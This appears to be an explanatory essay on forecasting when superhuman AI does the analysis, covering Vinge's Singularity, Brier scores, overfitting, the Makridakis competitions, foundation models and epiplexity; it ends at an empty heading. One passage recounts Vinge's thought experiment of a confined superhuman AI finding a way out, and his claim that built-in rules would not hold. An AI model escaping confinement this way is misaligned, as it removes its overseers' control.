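# Predicting social and technological events when superhuman AI systems do the analysis

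## The claim and the basic terms of forecasting

Forecasting is estimating how probable an outcome is before the event. People forecast elections, harvests, wars and the spread of new machines, mostly by relying on what has happened before. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that people will no longer be able to tell what is coming once machines out-think every human and draw on more variables than a human mind can take in. The best-known version of this argument comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer who taught at San Diego State University.

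### Vinge's argument

Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, expected technology to create entities with greater-than-human intelligence, and wrote that their arrival would mark a point where "our old models must be discarded". He called that point the Singularity, after the term in mathematics and physics for a place where a smooth, simple description fails. He did not mean that anything would become infinite. He gave this full statement of the idea in a talk at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* as his first attempt at the idea in print.

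Vinge's main reason is speed. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection works, because their solutions have to be tested in the real world. Humans can test solutions in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines running such simulations much faster still would make the future as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. The process would also accelerate, since more intelligent entities could build still more intelligent ones in even less time.

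Vinge distinguished "weak" superhumanity, a human-like mind running fast, from "strong" superhumanity, a mind that differs from the human mind in quality. A dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand years would probably not arrive at any human insight, and he thought the strong kind was the better guide to the world after the Singularity. In his account, science-fiction writers felt the consequence early, when they tried to write concrete stories about what technology might do and ran into an "opaque wall across the future" that was getting closer.

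The essay draws on two earlier remarks, neither of which is quite a claim about prediction. Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958 that his colleague, the mathematician John von Neumann, had spoken of accelerating progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. Vinge thought that von Neumann was thinking of ordinary technical progress, not superhuman minds. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It could therefore design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In the passage that Vinge quotes, Good worries about keeping the machine under control. Vinge pressed the further question of whether people could foresee what it would do.

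Vinge made this claim more strongly at some times than at others. In a remark that the writer Kevin Kelly quoted and Elon University reproduces, he called things beyond the Singularity "completely unknowable". Then in 1998 the economist Hanson, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, invited 34 people to examine the idea. Thirteen sent comments, and Vinge answered them. In *Singularity*, written during this exchange, Vinge (1998) narrowed his position to two claims: that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of progress, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

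That is a much milder thesis. A forecaster can still work with a future that is "less understandable", though the job is harder, but not with one that is "completely unknowable". The milder thesis also concerns understanding rather than prediction, and people can predict things they don't understand. Medieval sailors, for example, used tide tables centuries before Newton explained the tides. *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) collects several of the 1998 comments in a book chapter. In one of them, the philosopher Nick Bostrom objects to making unpredictability part of the definition of the Singularity at all, because progress could be very fast, and superintelligence real, while people still knew a fair amount about what would follow. He also points out that the strong thesis asserts a great deal. It implies that nobody could acquire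 such knowledge, in which case nobody would have a reason to steer towards a good outcome, because no present action would have foreseeable effects.

### Analysis alone, or analysis and action

Vinge's conclusion can apply to two quite different situations, and the case for it is much better in one than in the other.

Suppose first that the systems only analyse data, finding patterns that no person could find and producing answers, while everything else goes on as it would have without them. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, argued for something close to this. By Vinge's account, he held that people could confine superhuman machines, examine their results and use them safely. In this case it is hard to see why events should become any less predictable than before. Modelling a storm does not change its course. Someone who could forecast next month's election moderately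 well before an engineer switched the machine on can forecast it just as well afterwards. That person now ranks below a better forecaster but is no less accurate. The argument that events become unpredictable to people because machines analyse variables beyond human comprehension seems to confuse this loss of rank with a loss of accuracy.

In the acting version, the systems also invent, trade, build and persuade, or people do these things on their advice. Their influence is a new and powerful cause of events, and the records people forecast from predate it. Nearly all of Vinge's reasons apply to this version, because he wrote about superhuman intelligence driving progress, which a machine that only watched would not do. Forecasting such a world requires forecasting the systems' own choices. Under what later writers call Vinge's principle, one cannot predict exactly what a more intelligent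 agent will do in the area where it is more capable. Some regularities may still survive. Finney (1998), writing on the mailing list where the discussion continued, observed that ants predict some human behaviour and suggested that people might likewise predict some behaviour of minds far beyond their own.

Vinge would not have expected AI systems to stay limited to analysis. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house, with limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out over some years of the prisoner's own time. He also argued that building rules into the machine would not help, because rules strict enough to work would make it less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals. Both arguments are about how long the systems would stay confined, and neither gives a reason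 to think that they would make the world harder to forecast in the meantime. The line between analysis and action is not sharp, though, because an analysis changes the world once people act on it.

### Predictable by whom

Alexander Chislenko, another of the commentators in Brin and colleagues, centred his reply on the point that every prediction is made by an observer, who estimates the values of chosen quantities for a certain time ahead. He preferred the phrase "concept horizon" to "singularity" because a horizon implies somebody looking from a particular place. He thought most people had already reached the point where they could no longer follow the development of civilisation.

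"Unknowable", by contrast, does not specify an observer, so it could mean that nothing and no one could predict the event, that a human could not predict it without help, or that a human could not predict it even with access to the superhuman systems.

The answers can differ. No known method predicts when a particular radioactive atom will decay, and a cleverer analyst does not help. Weather models can forecast tomorrow's rain in a given town. Hardly anyone could follow their calculations, and nobody could do them by hand in time, but anyone who can read "70% chance of rain" can use the result. A farmer who consults the forecast does better than one who only looks at the sky.

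The claim that machines will predict some events that unaided people cannot is very probably true, and weather models already do this. The claim that people who can question the machines will be no better off is far bolder. Whether it holds depends on who controls the systems, whether their answers are honest, and whether people can tell good answers from bad ones. The boldest claim is that nothing could predict the events. Superhuman analysis alone doesn't support that claim, and arguments for absolute limits rest on other grounds. For example, *Don't Feel Bad If You Can't Predict the Future*, a column in *Communications of the ACM*, argues that chaotic events and human declarations defeat the predictions of both powerful machines and wise experts.

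### What a forecast is, and how to score one

A forecast, in the strict sense, is a probability, or a range with a probability attached, given in advance for an outcome that someone can later check. Many statements about the future don't meet this definition. Good wrote that it was "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would be built within the twentieth century. We can check that outcome, and no such machine was built, but the phrase could mean 51% or 95%. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, which gives a range of years but no probability.

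Suppose Good had said 60%. The usual way to mark such a forecast is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. Count the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, take the gap between the outcome and the forecast probability, and square it. Good's 60% would have scored (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower is better, and a confident miss costs far more than a confident hit leaves on the card. For a set of N forecasts one takes the average:

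Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here fᵢ is the probability given for event i and oᵢ is its outcome. Someone who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.25 whatever happens, so 0.25 is a convenient baseline for forecasting without any knowledge of the events.

A single score is weak evidence of skill, because a good forecaster can be unlucky. Over many forecasts, one can also check calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. About 70% of the events given a 70% probability should happen. Good forecasting requires more than calibration. If it rains in a town on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is well calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. That 30% is the base rate, the frequency of an event in comparable past cases. The base rate is the natural starting point for a forecast, but it requires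 comparable past cases. There are none for the world after the Singularity, which is why Vinge said he could offer only analogies, such as the rise of humankind among the animals.

A superforecaster is someone whose tested record places them among the most accurate forecasters of world events. The psychologist Philip Tetlock popularized the term. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability. If a contract pays one dollar if a certain party wins, and it trades at 60 cents, the price implies that the party has about a 60% chance. A trader who believes the chance is 70% expects to gain ten cents on each contract, and buying them pushes the price up.

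### Why 60% can be a good forecast

It is tempting to think that a forecaster who says 60% has hedged and failed to predict anything. The arithmetic is against this. Take a hundred events of which sixty will happen, and suppose that nothing within the forecaster's reach shows which sixty. Saying 60% every time produces an average score of 0.24. Saying 100% every time, which sounds more like a prediction, produces 0.40, because the forty misses each cost a full point. In general, if events of some kind happen with probability p and the forecaster says f, the expected score is

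p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term on the right is the forecaster's own error, which is zero when f equals p. The second term measures the uncertainty that the available information leaves, which the forecaster cannot reduce by being more honest or careful.

Better information can shrink that second term. Suppose an analyst sorts the same hundred events into sixty that each have a 90% chance and forty that each have a 15% chance. On average sixty still happen, and the analyst is as well calibrated as the first forecaster, but the analyst's expected score is 0.105, while the first forecaster's stays at 0.24. A person who copies the analyst's figures also expects 0.105, even without understanding how the analyst sorted the events. This example illustrates the analysis-only version. In the acting version, even the starting figure of 60% could be wrong, because it came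 from past cases, and systems that remake the world can make those cases irrelevant.

An event can therefore be predictable without being certain. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who also commented in Brin and colleagues, calls an event predictable when there are grounds for giving different futures different probabilities. His example is the American presidential election of 1996. Nobody could be certain beforehand that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the available information justified a very high probability that he would. Predictability in this sense comes in degrees, and for yes-or-no questions the expected Brier score measures it, from 0 for certainty to 0.25 for no idea. Vinge's strong thesis amounts to the claim that after the Singularity the best achievable score on most questions that matter will be close to 0.25. His milder thesis is compatible with anything from a small loss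 of accuracy to a very large one.

No one can yet measure those scores with a superintelligence at work, because today's AI systems are not superintelligences. They do better than people at some tasks and worse at others, whereas a superintelligence would greatly exceed the best humans in almost every intellectual field. Evidence about how well today's systems forecast, or about what happens when they act, therefore bears on Vinge's claim only if we extrapolate from them to much stronger systems.

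## Why human forecasting relies on small models

Vinge expected people to discard their old models once superhuman intelligence arrived. In forecasting, those models are mostly small, with a handful of variables, one equation, and a correction that the forecaster makes by hand. Forecasters keep them small because data are usually scarce and because people can follow and check only so many relations at once. A superhuman AI removes the second reason, but its intelligence does not give it more data.

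### The steps of a statistical forecast

Suppose a forecaster wants to predict the governing party's share of the vote in the next American presidential election. She starts by choosing comparable cases. The twenty elections from 1948 to 2024 are an obvious set. Nineteenth-century elections would give her more cases, but they took place before broadcasting and opinion polls, so she has to decide whether they are still relevant.

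Next she chooses variables, say economic growth in the election year. Then she fits the model, which means finding the numbers that bring the equation closest to past results, usually by making the sum of the squared misses as small as possible. Suppose she gets

vote share = 47% + 1.5 × growth

If economists expect growth of 2%, the forecaster uses her equation to extrapolate to a vote share of 50% for the governing party. If the equation was typically off by three points in past elections, she should give a range, perhaps a two-in-three chance of a result between 47% and 53%. Finally, she uses her judgment to adjust for what the equation leaves out. For example, a strong third candidate may be taking votes from the governing party, so she subtracts a point.

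Many business forecasts are simpler still and use only the past values of the series itself. The classic method is exponential smoothing:

next forecast = α × latest value + (1 − α) × last forecast

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that the forecaster picks or fits. In an example from Portland State University's *Exponential Smoothing Forecasting*, the last forecast was 128, the actual value was 133, and α is 0.3. The next forecast is 0.3 × 133 + 0.7 × 128 = 129.5, which corrects 30% of the miss. The last forecast came from the same formula, so older values still count, with weights that shrink from 0.3 to 0.21 to 0.147 and so on. Nau, in *Notes on forecasting with moving averages*, describes two extremes of forecasting from a series' own history: averaging all past values, and assuming that tomorrow will be like today. Exponential smoothing lies between them, and α sets how quickly the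 weights on older values shrink.

*Forecasting in social settings* (Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos, 2020) traces the method to Robert Brown, who needed to predict demand for thousands of items in navy warehouses after the Second World War. His staff had mechanical calculators, so the arithmetic had to be simple. In the early comparisons, his formulas were still more accurate than ARIMA models, a far more sophisticated family of equations.

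### Why a larger model can forecast worse

Growth is surely not the only thing that moves votes, and computers have made large equations cheap, so it may seem odd to stop at one or two variables. The reason lies in how forecast errors arise. Let the outcome be y = f(x) + ε, where f(x) is the part that depends on the forecaster's variables and ε is chance variation that averages zero. Imagine that history could run many times over, so that the forecaster got a different set of past cases, and a different fitted model, each time. Her average squared miss on a new case would be

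expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the variance of ε, which better use of the same variables cannot reduce. Bias is the gap between f(x) and the average of all the fitted forecasts, and it is large when a model omits something important. Variance measures how widely the fitted forecasts scatter around their average. The formula comes from splitting the forecast error into three pieces: the outcome minus f(x), f(x) minus the average forecast, and the average forecast minus the forecast actually made. When the sum of these pieces is squared and averaged, the cross terms vanish because the first and last pieces are independent and each average zero.

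Adding variables usually lowers the bias and raises the variance. Suppose that fifteen candidate predictors all really do affect the vote. A forecaster who knew their exact weights would still miss by three points, which is the noise. If she used only the best two and knew their weights exactly, she would miss by four. In practice she has to estimate the weights from past elections. Regression theory gives the following typical misses, in percentage points, if the relation is linear and the predictors follow bell curves:

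| Model | On the 20 past elections | On the next election | On the next election, given 200 past ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 predictors | 3.7 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| 15 predictors | 1.3 | 7.5 | 3.1 |

A model with fifteen predictors fits twenty past elections far better than a model with two, but it predicts the next election much worse. The forecaster has to estimate sixteen numbers (fifteen weights and a constant) from only twenty elections, so most of the patterns the large model finds are chance features of those elections, a problem called overfitting. With nineteen predictors, the fit would be perfect even if the predictors were random numbers. The small model forecasts better even though it leaves out thirteen factors that matter. The large model would predict better with data from 200 elections, but at one election every four years, collecting that data would take 800 years.

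Breiman (2001) warned in *Statistical Modeling* that letting the data pick the best few predictors is unstable. Someone who cuts fifteen variables down to four, then changes the data slightly and repeats the selection, will quite possibly get a different four and a different conclusion about which variables matter. There are 1,365 ways to choose four variables from fifteen, and many fit about equally well.

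### Scarce data and limited comprehension

A superhuman analyst with the same twenty elections, the same fifteen predictors and no other knowledge would face the same trade-off as a human forecaster. It could handle it better, for example by shrinking all fifteen weights towards zero instead of dropping thirteen of them, but it could not eliminate the variance.

People find it hard to understand and check a model with more than a few dimensions. Breiman recalls a 1993 seminar at which William Cleveland, a pioneer of checking models by plotting their errors, admitted that the technique could not reveal a bad fit in more than four or five dimensions. Comprehension also matters when others must approve a model. Bruce Hoadley, who worked at the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac, wrote in a comment on Breiman's article that lawyers and regulators sometimes had to approve a model before the firm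 could proceed, so the firm needed one they could interpret.

It can be hard to tell which limit caused a failure. In the 1970s Breiman worked on predicting the next day's ozone level in Los Angeles. His team had seven years of daily and hourly readings of more than 450 weather variables. They fitted large regressions to the first five years, pruned them, and tested the result on the last two. The final model gave too many false alarms, and Breiman considered the project a failure. Five years is only about 1,800 days, which is few for 450 variables and their combinations. The methods may also have been at fault, since Breiman thought they were primitive and regretted that he couldn't try again with newer ones.

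When data are scarce, a machine can look for more in related cases. A forecaster with twenty national election results might learn something from state results, or from elections in other countries, if she could work out how comparable they were. The history of forecasting competitions suggests that machines began to beat simple methods largely when they could use data from related cases. The Fragile Families Challenge, a contest in predicting families' later lives from survey records, tested the other remedy, recording far more about each case.

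### The Makridakis competitions

In a forecasting competition, the organisers hold back the latest part of each data series and score everyone's forecasts against it. The best known, the M competitions, are named after Spyros Makridakis of the University of Nicosia. In 1979 he and Michèle Hibon published a comparison in which simple methods did as well as statistically sophisticated ones. According to the University of Nicosia's *M1 competition*, statisticians replied that such results were impossible, and their criticism led to the first three competitions. Some earlier evidence supported the 1979 result. *Forecasting accuracy and system complexity* (1995) cites a 1978 review by J. Scott Armstrong in which large econometric models, which describe an economy with many linked equations, forecast no better than mechanical methods with a single equation.

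In the first competition, which appeared in 1982, the best method overall was simple exponential smoothing on data from which the organisers had removed the seasonal pattern. According to the summary in *Deep Learning and Linear Programming for Automated Ensemble Forecasting and Interpretation* (2022), sophisticated methods in the first three competitions generally failed to beat simple ones and did worse on noisy series. Variance is a natural explanation, since the 3,003 series in the third competition had only 14 to 126 observations each (*Human Vs. Machines*, 2024). Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos blame forecasters for wrongly assuming that the model that best fit the past would forecast best and that past patterns would continue unchanged.

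The fourth competition, M4, ended in 2018 and used 100,000 series. The results only partly favored machine learning. SAS's *M4 forecasting competition results and commentary* (2020) counts six entries that used machine learning alone, and all six did worse than a plain combination of three simple methods. The winner combined a neural network with exponential smoothing, and the runner-up used decision trees to weight nine simpler forecasting methods. Both learned from many series at once, which forecasters call cross-learning, and this in effect made up for the shortness of each series. The machine-learning entries that treated each series separately did poorly, as the review *Forecasting* (2020) points out.

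Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos ran several forecasting methods on data from three competitions. The method that came second in the M4 competition beat the others on nearly every measure, but its lead was modest. An average of exponential smoothing and ARIMA forecasts was almost as accurate on one standard measure of error, and was easier and faster to compute.

The clear win came in the M5 competition in 2020. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) describes a task in which entrants forecast 28 days of sales for 3,049 Walmart products in ten stores, along with totals by store, state and category, for 42,840 series in all. They also had data on prices, promotions and special events. The conditions were close to ideal for large models because the series rose and fell together and, by the final phase, there were 1,941 days of history, or roughly 59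 million daily sales figures.

The winner of M5, a South Korean undergraduate, YeonJun Im, built 220 models from decision trees and averaged six of them for each series. His error was 22.4% lower than that of the best benchmark, exponential smoothing. Winners of the two previous competitions had improved on their benchmarks by less than 10%. *A Survey of Deep Learning and Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2024) quotes the organisers as saying that all of the top 50 methods in M5 used machine learning. However, the organisers had descriptions of only 17 of those methods when they wrote their account in October 2020.

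Only 7.5% of the 5,507 teams beat exponential smoothing, and fewer than half beat the naive forecast, which just repeats the last value. Another 257 teams would have beaten exponential smoothing if they had chosen their best entry, but they had no way to know which it was, and their own checks probably misled them. The top 50 teams improved on the benchmark by an average of 40% for total sales, but by only about 3% for individual products. Total sales follow weekly and calendar patterns, while sales of one product in one shop are mostly zeros and small, irregular numbers. In terms of the formula above, better models had reduced bias and variance, and the remaining error for a single product was probably mostly noise.

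### Time-series foundation models

Since then developers have pushed cross-learning much further. A time-series foundation model is a large neural network trained on a huge mixed collection of series, such as traffic, sales and electricity demand. It can then forecast a new series from that series' history without any further fitting. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) calls such a forecast zero-shot if the series was not in the training data. Using such a model removes the third step of the election example, fitting an equation to the case at hand. It also changes the first step, because what the network learned from thousands of unrelated series takes the place of the comparable cases.

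Time series foundation models do fairly well on recent benchmarks. *LiveHouse-TS* (2026) compared them with classical statistical methods on ten live datasets, and the foundation models consistently did better overall, though no single one was best at both single-number forecasts and probabilities. But *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) cites benchmarks in which foundation models did not beat models carefully tuned for the task, and lost to statistical methods on irregular series. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) also cites work by Adler and colleagues on six public datasets, where the calibration of five foundation models got worse the further ahead they forecast, which matters for predicting distant events.

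These models are also hard to test, because a network trained on a large share of the world's public data may already have seen the answers. The popular benchmark GIFT-Eval contains 97 test cases from 55 datasets. In *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026), the version of the network with the lowest errors had training data that overlapped with 23 of those cases, so the paper does not count its score as zero-shot. A version trained without the overlap still ranked among the leaders. Newer benchmarks try to prevent such overlap. *TS-ICL* (2026) reports that a fairly compact model came close to much larger ones on one of these benchmarks, so size alone does not seem to determine accuracy.

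### Prediction without understanding

Nobody can read the reasons for a forecast off the weights of a large network. Breiman argued in 2001 that this kind of opacity should not count against a model. He described two cultures among people who analyse data. People in the first, which he guessed included 98% of statisticians, assume that a fairly simple equation with random noise generated the data, then estimate the equation's parameters and interpret them. People in the second treat the process that generated the data as a black box, search for any procedure that predicts well, and judge it on data that were not used to fit it.

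Breiman's main evidence was the gap in accuracy between single decision trees and random forests. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, and anyone can follow it. A random forest grows perhaps a hundred different trees and takes the majority vote. On a task of recognising letters of the alphabet, a single tree got 12.4% wrong and a forest 3.4%. On a diabetes dataset, though, the error fell only from 25.3% to 24.2%. Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction.

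He also attacked the idea that a readable model gives understanding. Thirty variables yield about 140,000 five-variable equations, and many may predict within 1% of the best even though they indicate that different variables matter. A person who reads one of these equations and feels that she understands the process may be mistaken. This is a good argument against treating a model as an explanation merely because it is small.

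The statistician Bradley Efron doubted that the new methods had escaped the trade-off between bias and variance. He wrote that if a procedure with more adjustable numbers than data points predicts well, some bias must be hidden in it. That seems right, and it explains why large models need not overfit as badly as the fifteen-predictor regression. Shrinking or pruning them introduces some bias but keeps the variance down.

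David Cox made the objection that matters most for forecasting. He accepted that a black box could be better when the future closely resembles the data, as in short-term economic forecasts and flood warnings. But he noted that people often want predictions for quite different conditions, such as the future course of the human form of mad cow disease in Britain, or what would happen to cancer rates if doctors cut their use of X-rays by a tenth. He argued that such predictions become more and more tentative without some understanding of the process. Breiman quoted the passage and answered, "I agree", although he thought Cox had left far too small a place for black boxes. Twenty years later, Robert Kass still objected to ranking prediction above explanation in his reply, *The Two Cultures*.

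The tide tables that sailors used before Newton illustrate Cox's point. A table is enough to predict high water until engineers build a barrier across the estuary. Someone who knows why the tide rises can see in advance that the table will fail, and may be able to work out a new one. But this requires the right theory, which social forecasters seldom have. Cox mentioned rational action theory in political science, which, as he understood it, explained the past excellently but failed to predict real politics.

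Small models also don't necessarily last longer. Hoadley's "Fat Scorecard" for credit used 27 characteristics of each customer, where about 15 was usual. It beat the thinner scorecard on test data from the original period and on new data from one, two and three years later. On the original test data, it also slightly beat a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. One dataset proves little, but this result does count against the idea that complicated models always fail first. It does not settle whether a bank should trust a forecast it cannot follow.

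### Stationarity

Hoadley could test his scorecard three years later because borrowers still behaved much as before. Forecasters call this stationarity, the assumption that the statistical relations in the past data still hold in the period they are forecasting. Under this assumption, sales can still grow every year and peak every December, as long as both patterns follow the same rule as before. In the election example, the forecaster assumes that a point of growth will still be worth 1.5 points of the vote.

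Complicated models depend as much as simple ones on the future resembling the past. Breiman wrote that the theory of black-box methods assumes only that the data are independent draws from the same unknown distribution. If the next case comes from a different distribution, good test results no longer guarantee that the model will predict it well. His remedy was to collect data under the new conditions and refit the model, which helps only after the change has happened. The credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac rebuilt some of its main products every 18 to 24 months for this reason.

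Exponential smoothing adapts crudely to change by giving older data progressively less weight. If sales jump from 100 to 200 and stay there, then with α set to 0.3 the next forecasts are 130, 151 and 166, and after seven periods more than nine-tenths of the gap has closed. Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos think that simple methods generally suffer less when the process changes, and that this partly explains their early wins. But the formula can't predict the jump itself or the effects of a new policy. The economist Robert Lucas thought models fitted to past data were unreliable for predicting policy effects, because people change their behaviour when policy changes.

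A foundation model may handle a break better than a forecaster who has only twenty elections to learn from, since its training data contain many sudden jumps, slumps and recoveries, and the new break may resemble one of them. The model then relies on a broader kind of stationarity, in which the ways that series change stay the same even when the behavior of a particular series does not. This advantage disappears when a change doesn't closely resemble anything in the record, and a forecaster then has to reason from causes, using whatever theory is available.

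## Which kinds of unpredictability a better analyst can remove

Forecasters call the error that remains after they have fitted a model as well as they can "noise". Some of it may be random for everyone, like the moment at which a radioactive atom decays. The rest only looks random because the forecaster lacks data, memory or computing power that another observer might have. A superhuman analyst could reduce this second part, which is observer-relative unpredictability.

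### Why a process looks random

Crutchfield and Feldman (2001), in *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed*, list five reasons why a natural process can seem unpredictable. They don't sort the list by remedy, but it is easy to do so:

| Why the process looks random | What would help |
|---|---|
| The observer does not know the rules | More intelligence, usually with more data |
| The process amplifies small differences | Better measurement, but only a little |
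| The observer describes the process badly, or uses an instrument that distorts it | More intelligence, or a better instrument |
| The measurements are inaccurate or too few | More and better data |
| The calculation is too long | More computing power, or a shortcut if one exists |

Crutchfield and Feldman illustrate bad description with a square wave, a signal that switches between two levels at regular intervals. Anyone who describes it as "high for a second, then low for a second" can predict it perfectly. Someone who insists on building it from smooth sine waves needs infinitely many of them, because any finite number leaves errors that a better description would remove and more data would not.

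Most natural processes look random for several of these reasons at once, so an analyst who removes one obstacle may gain little until she removes another. A process can also involve real chance, which leaves it partly unpredictable even after she has removed every obstacle in the table.

### A pattern that looks random to a short memory

One of Crutchfield and Feldman's examples is a string of ones and zeros that repeats this block of sixteen symbols forever:

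1010111011101110

An observer who only counts symbols finds that 11 out of every 16 are ones. Her best forecast is a 69% chance of a one every time, as if the symbols were tosses of a biased coin. If she remembers the last symbol, she can notice that a one always follows a zero. If she remembers the last three, she can predict the next symbol with certainty unless those three were 101, which happens five times in each cycle. A one follows 101 in three of the five cases and a zero in the other two. To tell the cases apart, she has to remember more symbols, up to twelve. Every run of twelve occurs only once per cycle, so it determines everything that follows.

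| Symbols remembered | Best expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.215 |
| 1 | 0.170 |
| 3 | 0.075 |
| 8 | 0.031 |
| 12 | 0 |

The sequence is the same in every row. Only the observer's memory differs.

An observer who discovers such patterns by counting also needs a lot of data, because there are 4,096 possible runs of twelve symbols and the number doubles with each extra symbol. Crutchfield and Feldman point out that this usually restricts experimenters to short runs, especially when the process drifts. Intelligence can replace data in this case because the rule is simple, and someone who guesses that the block repeats could confirm it from a few dozen symbols.

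Crutchfield and Feldman measure unpredictability with entropy. An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, and the entropy is the average surprise. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss, and a coin that lands heads 70% of the time has 0.88 bits. The repeating sequence has an entropy of 0.90 bits per symbol for the observer who only counts ones, and zero for the observer who remembers twelve symbols. The entropy rate is the uncertainty per symbol that remains even with unlimited memory, and it is zero for any repeating sequence.

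An observer who ignores the memory in a process mistakes that memory for randomness. For example, if a process repeats every sixteen symbols, it takes 4 bits to specify a place in the cycle. If the observer measures the entropy of a run of sixteen symbols and divides by sixteen, she gets 4/16 = 0.25 bits per symbol, though the true rate is zero. If she instead assumes that she knows her place in the cycle when she doesn't, the process looks more predictable than it is.

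Other processes mix real chance with hidden order. In another of their examples, a source outputs the results of two fair coin tosses as ones and zeros, then outputs a one if the tosses differed or a zero if they matched, and repeats. All four pairs of neighboring symbols are equally common, so the output looks like fair coin tosses to an observer who tracks only pairs, and she scores 0.25. An observer who knows the rule and her place in the cycle can predict every third symbol, which lowers her average score to 0.167. A superintelligence that only watched the output would not beat 0.167 either, because the past symbols contain no information about the next toss.

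### Pseudorandom sequences

Programmers can also make a sequence that has a short, exact rule and still looks random to everyone who lacks one small piece of information. A pseudorandom generator is a program G that stretches a seed of k random bits into a much longer string of n bits. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the standard definition from cryptography. Let D be any test that reads a string and outputs 1 or 0, and that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of k. Then

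|Pr[D(G(s)) = 1] − Pr[D(u) = 1]| < negl(k)

where s is a random seed, u is a string of n truly random bits, and negl(k) shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of k. In words, no feasible test can distinguish the generator's output from coin tosses except by a negligible margin. The definition is equivalent to one about forecasting: nobody with feasible computing power who has seen all the bits so far can guess the next one noticeably better than by tossing a coin.

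Anyone who knows the seed can run the program and predict every bit. The obvious approach for anyone else is to try every possible seed. A 128-bit seed has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a machine that tested a billion billion every second would need roughly ten trillion years to try them all.

A better analyst might find a shortcut for predicting a pseudorandom generator's output, because nobody has proved that true pseudorandom generators exist. They exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography relies on the conjecture that such functions exist. If the conjecture is true, a superintelligence with feasible computing power can't predict the output of a true pseudorandom generator through better analysis alone, though it could if it obtained the seed.

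### Time-bounded entropy and epiplexity

If such a sequence has a million bits and is generated from a 128-bit seed, its ordinary entropy is at most 128 bits, because the seed determines the whole sequence. That figure is misleading for any observer without unlimited computing power, so Finzi and colleagues define two quantities that depend on an observer's computing budget, T.

Imagine sending a dataset X to someone in two parts. The first part is a program P that gives a probability for every possible dataset. The second is the data itself, in a code based on those probabilities. The code takes log₂ 1/P(X) bits, so a program that predicts the data well makes the second part short. Among all programs that run within T steps, let P* be the one with the shortest expected total:

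P* = the program P that minimises |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

epiplexity: S_T(X) = |P*|

time-bounded entropy: H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and E is the average over possible datasets. Epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity, measures how much structure an observer with this budget can extract. Time-bounded entropy measures how much still looks random to that observer.

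Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy are both small for the repeating block of sixteen. Coin tosses have almost no epiplexity and one bit of entropy per toss. Finzi and colleagues prove that pseudorandom output looks almost the same as coin tosses to a polynomial-time observer. For n bits of such output, the time-bounded entropy is between n − 2 − nε and n + c, and the epiplexity is at most c + nε, where c is a constant and ε is negligible. Our million bits therefore have close to a million bits of time-bounded entropy.

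Finzi and colleagues also trained language models to predict cellular automata. Each automaton was a row of 64 cells, and at every step a fixed rule set each cell to 0 or 1 based on its own value and its two neighbors' values. The models had to predict the row after 48 steps from the first row. The researchers tested three rules, all equally short and none involving chance. With rule 15, the models soon predicted about as well as possible. With rule 30, they made no progress. With rule 54, they improved slowly and extracted a lot of structure, though some apparent randomness remained.

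The last row of rule 30 was predictable, even though the language models failed to predict it. An ordinary program can compute it by applying the rule in 48 × 64 = 3,072 cell updates, which a cheap computer completes almost instantly. The language models had to predict the last row directly from the first, without computing the rows between. A small predictor with the right procedure can therefore outperform a much larger one without it.

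Another experiment separated the effects of missing data from those of limited computing power. The researchers ran rule 30 for four steps on a row of 32 cells but hid h of the starting cells from the network. At best, the network was left with h bits of uncertainty, and the computing power it needed to reach that level grew exponentially with h. With enough computing power, an analyst can work out what the hidden cells might have been, but can't tell which possibility was real until later evidence rules out the others.

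A stronger analyst can sometimes use a simpler model. On rule 54, Finzi and colleagues compared networks that predicted the last row directly with networks that worked through the rows in between. When computing power was limited, the direct networks did better. Their epiplexity grew with more computing power, probably because they were learning more kinds of moving pattern and what happens when these collide. Above a certain amount of computing power, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better with much lower epiplexity, probably because they had found the short rule and could now apply it repeatedly. The researchers consider this case unusual. With natural data, they expect that more computing power will generally uncover more structure, so the best model will usually get longer.

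### The effect on other observers

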